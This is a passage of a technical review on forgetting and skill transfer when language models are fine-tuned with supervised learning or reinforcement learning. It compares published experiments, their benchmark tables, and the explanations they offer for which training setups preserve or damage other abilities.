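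Rewarding format also affected how much the Qwen model forgot. When Cai and colleagues rewarded only correct mathematics answers, the mathematics score dropped sharply during later chat training. When the reward also required markers around the reasoning and the response in a strict order, the score started lower but kept rising during chat training. The runs differed in other settings too, so format may not fully explain the difference.

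Another result suggests that answer format matters. After training on mathematics, chat and then instruction following, the Qwen model scored 0.9 in mathematics. When chat came before mathematics, it scored 59.9. The lower-scoring model did better than the other on general knowledge and logic puzzles, so its mathematics score was probably low because the marking program could no longer find its answers, not because it had forgotten nearly all its mathematics.

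### Lost ability or changed habit?

A lower score may come from a change in answer format, length or style rather than a lost ability. If a different prompt restores the score without further training, as it did on MBPP for the model trained on logic puzzles, the ability was still there.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used this test on models they had fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Scores on commonsense questions fell in all 12 versions they compared, and the deficit was 3.0 points. When they asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. A loss that appears in every training run can therefore still come from the answer format.

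A rougher check is to count only answers that ended with the line the prompt asked for. The fine-tuned Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 92.9 to 83.3 overall, but only from 96.0 to 95.8 among these answers. The smaller drop may understate the loss, since the model could have omitted the line mostly on harder problems.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) separately tested what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. They fine-tuned seven chat models, with up to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. SFT caused the largest losses and DPO smaller ones. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model improved slightly on tests of knowledge and instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

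Brief retraining may restore the score if a new prompt doesn't. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. Its score on a safety test fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model brought the score back to about 99%. It is hard to believe that ten examples erased everything the model had learned about safety and that ten more taught it again.

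Zheng and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with invented people, so they knew exactly which facts the model had learned. They trained a new model on the birthdays, universities, employers and other details of 100,000 people, and then on answering questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

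To find out whether the model still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining included none of the facts in the test, so the model could answer correctly only if it had kept them. Its accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when it was retrained after 150 steps of training on new people, and to 96% when it was retrained after all of that training. They call this apparent loss of knowledge spurious forgetting. They conclude that the model had lost its "task alignment", which here means the ability to apply its knowledge to a task and is unrelated to safety.

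Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can disappear from a model's answers and then return. They split the possible answers to each kind of question about a person, such as their home town, into two lists. They first trained a small model on two groups of people, one with answers from the first list and one with answers from the second, and then only on new people with answers from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though those people never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

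The collapse happens because questions about different people have so much in common. An update on one new fact also shifts the model's internal state for similar questions about everyone else. In a simplified version of the model, the state $h$ for an old fact changes at the rate

$$\dot{h} \approx -\alpha\, \bar{\delta},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the questions have in common and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts with respect to their own internal states. Early on, nearly all the updates favour the second list, so they add up to a common push towards it. The model then picks answers from the wrong list for the first group, although it still has the information that distinguishes one person from another.

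The recovery depends on a normalisation layer, which keeps the internal state at a fixed length, so the part specific to each person shrinks as the common part grows. The model eventually needs the specific part to get the new people right, so further training reduces the common part and the old answers return. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline comes from changes to individual facts, which the subtraction doesn't undo.

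OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, showed the same pattern when trained on random facts about invented people. But when it was trained on the manufacturers of real products, its recall of old facts never recovered on its own. The kind of product hints at the manufacturer, so the common push remained useful. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect. So even forgetting that lasts throughout training may be mostly a loss of access to facts the model still stores.

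Researchers can also look for the information inside the network. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) did this by training a linear classifier on the frozen internal features of networks that sort inputs into categories. Replaying a small number of old examples kept the old categories separable in those features, but the network's own outputs needed far more replay to stay accurate. A successful classifier shows that the information is present, but not that the network can use it without further training.

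Recovery is harder to interpret for skills than for facts. Practising half of a set of mathematics problems can teach a model methods that solve the other half, so it may relearn a skill it had really lost. A fair test therefore has to compare the time relearning takes with the time the original learning took.

By that standard, the mathematics recovery that Ding and colleagues found is ambiguous. The extra round added 8.4 points in 135 steps, while the original mathematics stage had added 6.9 points in 180 steps. Relearning was faster, and most of the gain came early, but the difference is too small to show that the model had kept the whole skill. When they repeated the experiment on one of Microsoft's Phi models, it recovered from training on question answering in 45 steps, compared with 1,065 steps of original mathematics training, but it had lost only 0.6 points.

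## Does reinforcement learning do less damage than supervised fine-tuning?

RL has damaged other skills less than SFT in most direct comparisons. But in many of them, researchers trained the SFT models on another model's answers, used larger training steps or stopped training early, so part of the gap may come from how they ran SFT.

### An audit of open models

Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 open models, most of which other teams had trained to reason. They used the Transferability Index to compare each model with the one it was made from. For non-reasoning tasks, the index was negative for all nine SFT models in their main comparison and positive for five of the six RL models.

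However, all six RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from chat models, which had more instruction-following ability to lose. Four of the models show how much this matters:

| Model | Method | Starting model | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT | Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 12.0 → 56.3 | 80.0 → 47.7 |
| SimpleRL-7B | RL | Qwen2.5-7B, base | 3.3 → 15.7 | 47.4 → 48.4 |
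| LIMO-32B | SFT | Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 16.7 → 56.7 | 79.1 → 75.9 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | Qwen2.5-32B, base | 10.7 → 57.0 | 83.8 → 59.8 |

The two 7-billion-parameter models ended with almost the same IFEval score, although one had lost 32 points and the other had gained 1. The SFT model had also learned far more mathematics. The two larger models reached the same AIME score, and there the RL model lost 24 points on IFEval while the SFT model lost 3. (The base model's 83.8 is suspiciously high, since the chat version scored only 79.1, so the true loss may be smaller.)

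Some of the RL models' good results are also weaker than they look. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, has an index of +104.5, mainly because its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3. Its IFEval score fell.

### The controlled study

The three models that Huan and colleagues trained themselves allow a fairer comparison, because all of them started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. For the two SFT models, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions with or without long reasoning, and they kept those with the correct final answer. For the RL model, they rewarded correct final answers using GRPO, which compares several of the model's own answers to each problem.

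| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 60.4 | 42.6 | 29.7 | 69.2 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 52.0 | 85.0 | 55.9 | 21.9 | 42.3 |
| SFT, no long reasoning | 16.0 | 77.2 | 48.7 | 23.5 | 41.4 |
| RL | 55.7 | 87.8 | 57.7 | 40.6 | 70.0 |

SFT with long reasoning is the best comparison for RL because the two trained models scored about the same on these mathematics tests. Both methods improved performance on science, but SFT lowered the coding score by 8 points while RL raised it by 11, and only SFT harmed instruction following.

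A second pair of models gave a similar result. Both started from the same base model and trained on a broader set of questions that included chemistry and business. The SFT version scored 19.7 on LiveCodeBench and 31.7 on IFEval, while the RL version scored 32.9 and 72.0.

Huan and colleagues measured how far training had moved each model's next-token probabilities from the base model's. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The RL model's divergence was 0.084 on MATH500 and 0.019 on IFEval, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 for SFT without long reasoning.

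They also projected the models' internal states onto the two main directions of variation and measured how far the centre moved. On mathematics it moved 8.5 units with RL and 19.2 with long-reasoning SFT. On non-reasoning tasks the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the models' IFEval scores differed by 28 points. The size of the shift therefore can't explain the loss in instruction following.

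In one case, when asked to write a resignation email in a particular format, the SFT model spent thousands of tokens repeatedly going over the instructions, while the RL model just wrote the email. This looks more like a habit of reasoning at length, picked up from the training data, than a lost ability to write emails.

The study held the starting model and the problems constant, but not much else. The SFT models learned from a different model's answers, while the RL model learned from its own 16 attempts at each problem, including the wrong ones. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 50 times higher for SFT (0.00005) than for RL (0.000001). SFT went through the data only one and a half times.

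### The on-policy argument

The main explanation for RL's advantage is that RL is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just produced. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 30% of the time and in style B 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. RL makes the right answers more common, and if it removes all the wrong ones while keeping the 3:1 ratio of A to B, the model ends at 75% A and 25% B.

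SFT instead pulls the model towards whatever answers are in the training data. If the teacher always writes in style B, the model has to give up style A as well, although there was nothing wrong with it. Both models now get every question right, but SFT has moved the model further. For old probabilities $p$ and new probabilities $q$, the distance is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)},$$

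which is $\log 2.5 = 0.92$ for the RL solution and $\log 10 = 2.30$ for the SFT solution.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that the smallest change that makes a model always correct is to remove its wrong answers and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The size of that change is $-\log p(S)$, where $p(S)$ is the probability that the original model answers correctly. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a basic form of RL converges to the always-correct model closest to the original. Neural networks don't generally satisfy those assumptions, so the theorem explains a tendency of RL but doesn't guarantee it.

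The formula also implies that if the model is right only 1% of the time, even the smallest move has a size of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. On-policy training should therefore protect other skills best when the model already gets the new task right fairly often.

### Is KL divergence the cause?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved. They measured forgetting with six benchmarks, including IFEval and HumanEval. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task with RL, but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and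 14 billion parameters.

The learning rates here were similar, from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and up to 0.00005 for RL. The RL runs also had no penalty for moving away from the original model, so RL's advantage doesn't depend on taking smaller steps. But the SFT models were again trained to copy other models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. This required hundreds of runs, so they used a small network that classified images of clothes and handwritten digits. They trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even digit and any odd digit for an odd one. Many sets of answers were therefore equally correct, as with open-ended questions to a language model.

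The KL divergence between the old and new networks, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Changes in the weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

A correlation doesn't show that moving the network further causes more forgetting, so another test changed the training labels. SFT on the correct labels calculated to move the network least caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL itself. In this small network, forgetting depended on which answers the network learned to give, and RL was only one way to find answers that caused little forgetting.

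RL also differs from SFT because it pushes the model away from wrong answers. To separate this from the effect of on-policy data, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model on chemistry with four methods:

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

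The two on-policy methods caused little forgetting, and SimPO behaved like SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore wasn't what protected the other skills.

### How fresh do the answers need to be?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about on-policy data but were less convinced by KL divergence. They trained 1- to 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or the number game CountDown. For SFT, they used correct answers generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, which included mathematics and safety but not coding.

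| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CountDown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CountDown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

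These losses are very large for two passes through about 10,000 examples, and some of them probably reflect a change in how the model responds rather than lost ability. After SFT on CountDown, Llama's success rate on a test of ordinary chat fell from 41.6% to zero, which suggests that the model was treating every prompt as a number puzzle.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the RL method one at a time. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model changed little, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's comparison between answers also caused little forgetting. That result is less convincing because the simpler algorithm often taught the model much less. On CountDown, it raised Llama's score by only 7.5 points.

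SFT on the model's own answers also caused damage when the answers came only from the original model. In the two smallest models, the losses were 3 to 35 points, and in three of six cases the loss was greater than with the larger model's answers. On-policy data may still be what matters, because these answers no longer matched what the model would write once training had changed it.

When Chen and colleagues collected new answers before each pass through the data, SFT reached about the same score on the trained task with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also did much less damage than usual. These results are the strongest evidence that the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm.

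Fresh answers aren't always best for learning the new task, however. In on-policy distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that answers saved from the original student worked better than fresh ones in 14 of 17 pairs of models. The paper mainly measured mathematics scores, not forgetting.

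Chen and colleagues' evidence on KL divergence is more mixed than that in *RL's Razor*. Across their small models, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, so it explained about 27% of the variation. RL on CountDown produced a KL divergence of 70.6 in the small Llama model without any average loss, while SFT on its own answers to knowledge questions produced a divergence of only 3.0 in the small Qwen model, which lost 14 points elsewhere. KL divergence evidently can't be compared between tasks. Even within one task, the kind of SFT with the larger divergence sometimes caused less forgetting, although RL always had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss.

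Chen and colleagues also suggest why RL might protect old skills, using a simulation in which bell curves represent the model's abilities. SFT trains on samples from the target answers and stretches the model to cover them, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also explains, while RL trains on samples from the model itself. With a single curve, RL lost slightly more of the old ability than SFT did. With one curve for old abilities and another near the new task, RL could move the second towards the target and leave the first in place. When the researchers moved the target further away, RL began to cause forgetting too.

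### Smaller steps

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, blame much of the reported damage on high learning rates. They fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models on medical calculations and on matching products to shoppers' searches, then tested instruction following, arithmetic and coding. A learning rate of 0.000001 largely preserved these skills, and the models usually learned the new task about as well as they did at higher rates. Huan and colleagues had used 50 times that rate for SFT.

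Lin and colleagues derive an upper limit on the loss in general ability. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task and a step size $\lambda$, the limit has the form

$$k_1\,\Delta + k_2\,\Delta^2\,\lambda,$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the limit never reaches zero. Their results also show some remaining damage. After SFT at the lowest rate, Gemma 3 4B averaged 67.3% on the general tests, compared with 76.4% for a blend of the fine-tuned and original models.

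The analysis also links learning rates to the on-policy argument, because the constants depend heavily on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If the model gives the next token in a training answer probability $p$, SFT pushes up that token's score with a strength of $1-p$, which is 0.1 for a token with 90% probability and 0.99 for one with 1%. Another model's answers usually contain more of these low-probability tokens than the model's own answers, so training on them changes the model more at the same learning rate.

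Limiting the effect of low-probability tokens should therefore reduce forgetting, even when the training answers were not written by the model itself. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* limits their influence on each update and reports 11.54% less forgetting than ordinary SFT.

Learning rate can't explain the whole difference between RL and SFT. RL did better in *RL's Razor* at similar rates, although Shenfeld and colleagues didn't try SFT below 0.00001 on their language models. Chen and colleagues used a rate of 0.000005 for their larger models, and Llama still lost up to 38.5 points after SFT. When they lowered the rate for SFT on a model's own answers, the model forgot less but couldn't reach the same score on the new task, even with ten passes through the data. Lin and colleagues showed that SFT can do much less damage than usual, but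 they didn't train any models by RL, so their results don't show whether SFT can match it.

### Longer training and better answers

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge Huan and colleagues' SFT results most directly, in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They used the same base model, teacher and learning rate as Huan and colleagues, with about 20,000 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics, only a little better at coding and worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues had found. After eight passes, it was better than the base model at all three.

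The model's answers became very long early in training, and scores were usually lowest when the answers were longest. Later the answers got shorter and the scores recovered. The model seems to have picked up the teacher's habit of reasoning at length before it learned to reason well, so Huan and colleagues may have stopped training before the scores could recover. More updates alone didn't produce the full recovery. With the same number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 problems raised the coding score to 51.7, while a single pass through 20,000 raised it to 45.4.

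The training answers mattered as well. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Teacher's full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Teacher's final solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Teacher's reasoning on CountDown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

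The first three data sets after the baseline use the same problems, so the mathematics itself can't explain why coding scores fell 17 points after training on the human-written solutions. Those solutions were often short and missing steps. Training on full reasoning, however, made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Patterns such as justifying a harmful answer as educational appeared in 67% of its responses to such requests, compared with 6% for the base model.

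Ren and colleagues also trained the same model by GRPO on the same problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results for general skills were mixed. They caution that the two methods used different amounts of compute and that GRPO's results depend heavily on its settings.

Their results apply mainly to capable base models. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gained little or got worse on every test. A base model also hasn't yet learned most of what a chat model could forget. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average drop of 33.2 points in general abilities after SFT, including instruction following and multilingual understanding. LIMO-32B kept most of its skills in Huan and colleagues' audit, but *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that SFT on the LIMO mathematics data lowered scores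 in nearly every subject for three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### When RL causes large losses

RL doesn't reliably protect other skills. In Li and colleagues' experiment, RL on CountDown cut a base model's average coding score by more than half. Ren and colleagues instead used SFT on long CountDown solutions, and their model's coding score rose. The RL result fits the limit on the on-policy argument, since the model had solved only 1% of the CountDown problems before training and had to change a lot to learn the task. But Li and colleagues' results depended heavily on answer formats, so their experiment isn't a clean test.

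Other losses appeared when RL on one domain followed RL on another. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, for example, RL on mathematics erased Llama 3.1 8B's earlier gains in chat. Two of the SimpleRL models that Huan and colleagues tested lost 8 and 10 points on GPQA. On-policy training keeps the model close to its old answers on the training prompts, but it does not check the model's answers on other prompts.

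### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would train copies of one finished chat model on the same problems in at least four ways: SFT on another model's answers, SFT on answers the model generated at the start, SFT on answers it regenerates regularly during training, and RL. All the SFT answers would have to be correct and about equally long, so that the effects of quality or length wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of on-policy data.

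To compare RL with supervised fine-tuning fairly, researchers would need to search separately for each method's best learning rate, down to at least 0.000001, and best training length. They would then compare models that had reached the same score on the new task, because a method that teaches less will usually damage less. They would also need to repeat each run with several seeds and test the other skills with more than one prompt format. The new tasks should include one that the model already gets right fairly often and one that it almost never does, since RL should have a clear advantage only on the easier task, according to the on-policy argument.

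## When do several skills improve together?

Several skills usually improve together when the training includes problems from all of them. A skill left out of the training may improve or decline. Training on one domain after another can also work, but some orders give much worse results than others with the same data.

### Mixing mathematics, coding and puzzles

In experiments by Li and colleagues, RL on mathematics alone lowered the average coding score. They also trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on combinations of their mathematics, coding and puzzle data. The table gives averages over three mathematics tests, two coding tests and two puzzle tests, and over all seven.

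| Training data | Mathematics | Coding | Puzzles | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 45.1 |
| Coding | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics and coding | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 48.9 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Puzzles and coding | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
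| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |

(Li and colleagues don't state the coding score for all three domains, but it follows from their other averages.)

The model trained on both mathematics and coding did about as well in mathematics as the model trained only on mathematics, and about as well in coding as the model trained only on coding. Training on mathematics alone had lowered the coding score by 3 points, while training on both raised it by nearly 8 points.

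Training on mathematics and puzzles together lowered the coding average by 22.6 points, although training on puzzles alone had raised it. The effect of a mixture therefore can't be predicted by adding up the effects of its parts. The whole drop was on HumanEval, so the answer format may again be responsible. Adding 12,000 coding problems to the mixture prevented the drop.

Puzzle scores were highest after training on puzzles alone. Li and colleagues conclude that puzzles demand specialisation, but the result may simply reflect how often each puzzle was repeated. Training on puzzles alone went through the data 25 times, compared with 12 for any mixture that included mathematics, so the model saw each puzzle about twice as often. Adding coding to mathematics and puzzles left the puzzle score unchanged, which also suggests that repetition mattered more than the number of domains.

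### Which domains benefit from the others?

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six domains: mathematics, coding, science, logic, simulation and tables. In simulation tasks, the model works out what a program does without running it. The researchers used RL to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, and then on all 18,000 together.

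Mathematics, coding and science scores improved readily when the model trained on other domains, but logic, simulation and table scores improved little unless the model trained on those tasks. The pattern was similar at both model sizes.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that whether skills improve together depends on pretraining. Pretraining data includes a lot of mathematics, code and science, so RL on almost any reasoning task may bring out abilities the base model already has in those areas. The data includes far fewer logic-grid puzzles, so the model has to learn to solve them. The researchers didn't vary the pretraining data, so this remains a hypothesis.

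They found some support for it by giving models many attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the version trained on all six domains when both had 64 attempts. RL had apparently made the model more likely to find solutions that it could already find with enough attempts. But on logic-grid puzzles, the trained model solved problems that the base model couldn't solve even with many attempts. The larger base model never caught up on AIME, so RL may also have taught that model some new mathematics.

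The gains from training on other domains also depended on the difficulty of the test. Scores on MATH500, HumanEval and MBPP rose easily, while scores on the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench rose much less. One would expect this pattern if part of the gain came from learning to present an answer. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit this problem by training every model until its scores levelled off. This ensures that each model has time to learn the format, but it doesn't remove the part of the gain over the base model that comes from learning it.

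*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's MATH500 score rose by 18 to 26 points whether it was trained on mathematics, science, logic or a varied set of puzzles. Its score on Knights-and-Knaves logic problems reached 98% after training on logic but no more than 33% after training on anything else.

The science results are harder to interpret. The model started at about 10% on GPQA and reached 20% after training on mathematics. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should get 25% right. The model must often have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read, both before and after training.

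In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on all 18,000 problems matched or beat the specialists on their own domains. It had as many problems from each domain as the specialist did, but six times as many in total, so the comparison does not control for training compute. The researchers also chose each model's checkpoint by its average score across all domains, which puts the specialists at a disadvantage.

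A larger run suggests that training on a broader mix of problems may limit gains in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model on all 92,000 of their problems and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team had trained from the same base with a focus on mathematics. The broader model scored 29.3 on LiveCodeBench and 45.2 on logic-grid puzzles, while Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 22.0 and 0.5. On AIME 2024, however, the broader model scored 34.9 and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 47.5. The two teams used different mathematics data and settings, so the broader mix may not be the cause of the lower AIME score.

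Making the mathematics harder also had mixed effects. After 200 steps of RL on difficult problems only, the smaller model's best AIME score was 21.7, compared with 15.8 after training on problems of all levels. But its best HumanEval score was lower, at 73.1 instead of 82.3, and its HumanEval accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps. LiveCodeBench scores hardly differed. Kou and colleagues had found that hard mathematics problems helped coding most, but they used SFT, and their final check included only LiveCodeBench.

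### The order of training

Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science and logic in all six orders, with 5,000 problems per domain, and then on a mixture of the three. The first row of the table gives each specialist's score in its own domain.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate specialists | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
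| Logic → mathematics → science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics → logic → science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Mathematics → science → logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic → science → mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science → logic → mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Science → mathematics → logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

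(Yang and colleagues print 69.99 as the average for the best sequence, but its scores imply 69.3, slightly below the specialists' average.)

The best and worst sequences differ by 13 points, although the model trained on the same problems in both. Training on mathematics before science was consistently better, even when the researchers repeated the experiment with varied puzzles in place of logic. Across the 12 sequences, every model that learned mathematics before science scored higher in both subjects than every model that learned science before mathematics, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

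The cause is unclear, and Yang and colleagues say they don't explain it. With only two domains, training on mathematics and then science gave scores of 83.3 in mathematics and 40.8 in science, while the reverse order gave 77.8 and 25.4. A science score of 25.4 is about what guessing would produce, so the mathematics training may have taught the model to stop answering with an option letter. But this wouldn't explain why the mathematics score was also lower when science came first.

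Science training lowered the logic score whether it came before or after logic training, but mixing the two avoided the loss. The mixed model scored 95.4 on logic, compared with 88.1 for the logic specialist. That advantage is doubtful because the specialist had scored 97.7 on the logic test at the end of its training run.

Mixing gave the best average in both sets of experiments, but it doesn't always preserve every gain. When Cai and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of mathematics and open-ended chat, it did worse in each domain than a model trained only on that domain. Raising the share of mathematics improved the mathematics score, but even a mixture with 90% mathematics didn't match training on mathematics alone. A program checked the mathematics answers while a preference model scored the chat, so the two kinds of training may have encouraged different styles of answer.

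*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, compares RL on a mix of domains with RL on single domains. The mixed run earned less reward in each domain during training, yet its test scores were similar or better, so the extra reward in the single-domain runs evidently didn't reflect more skill. Mixed training also kept scores high on AlpacaEval, a chat test, without lowering IFEval scores. The report credits a judge model that kept rewarding well-formed chat answers during the mixed run.

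### Nemotron-Cascade

The most detailed record of a successful sequence comes from NVIDIA. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, started from Qwen3 base models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They first used SFT on millions of answers covering chat, mathematics, coding, science, tool use and software engineering. Five stages of RL followed:

1. RLHF, with a 72-billion-parameter model of human preferences as the judge.
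2. Instruction following, with a program that checks whether the answer obeys each instruction.
3. Mathematics, with a program that checks the final answer.
4. Contest programming, with tests that the code must pass.
5. Software engineering, in which the model repairs bugs in real projects and another model compares its repair with the human one.

The researchers tested the models after every stage. The table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter model, which always reasons before it answers. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and ArenaHard uses a GPT-4 model to judge chat answers. IFBench tests instructions that are less familiar than those in IFEval, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs.

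| Test | SFT | RLHF | Instructions | Mathematics | Coding | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.9 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.0 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| GPQA | 68.3 | 71.3 | 70.1 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 69.6 |
| ArenaHard | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| IFEval | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| IFBench | 24.3 | 25.6 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
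| AIME 2024 | 86.9 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 75.2 | 78.0 | 77.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 39.6 | 43.1 |

Wang and colleagues also trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one that always reasons and a "unified" one that can answer with or without reasoning. These are all the falls in their scores, in points, from one stage to the next:

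| Stage | 8B, always reasons | 8B, unified |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | IFEval 20.8 | IFEval 20.7 |
| Instructions | ArenaHard 3.6, AIME 2025 2.8, GPQA 2.1, MMLU-Pro 1.4, LiveCodeBench v6 1.4, v5 1.3, SWE-bench 0.9, AIME 2024 0.8, MMLU 0.1 | MMLU-Pro 3.3, ArenaHard 2.1, GPQA 0.7, LiveCodeBench v6 0.5 |
| Mathematics | ArenaHard 2.3, IFBench 2.3, GPQA 1.4 | ArenaHard 1.0, GPQA 0.4, IFBench 0.1 |
| Coding | AIME 2024 1.9, IFEval 1.6 | IFBench 2.3, AIME 2025 1.4, IFEval 1.4, AIME 2024 1.1 |
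| Software engineering | GPQA 1.0, IFBench 0.4, AIME 2025 0.4, MMLU 0.3 | LiveCodeBench v5 1.0, v6 0.4, GPQA 0.9, IFEval 0.5, AIME 2025 0.4 |

All three models scored higher on all 11 tests at the end of training than after SFT. The only large losses were on IFEval after RLHF, and the next stage more than made up for them. No other score fell by more than 3.6 points. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the small changes in the last three stages to variation between test runs and the choice of checkpoint, which is plausible because small rises are just as common as small falls.

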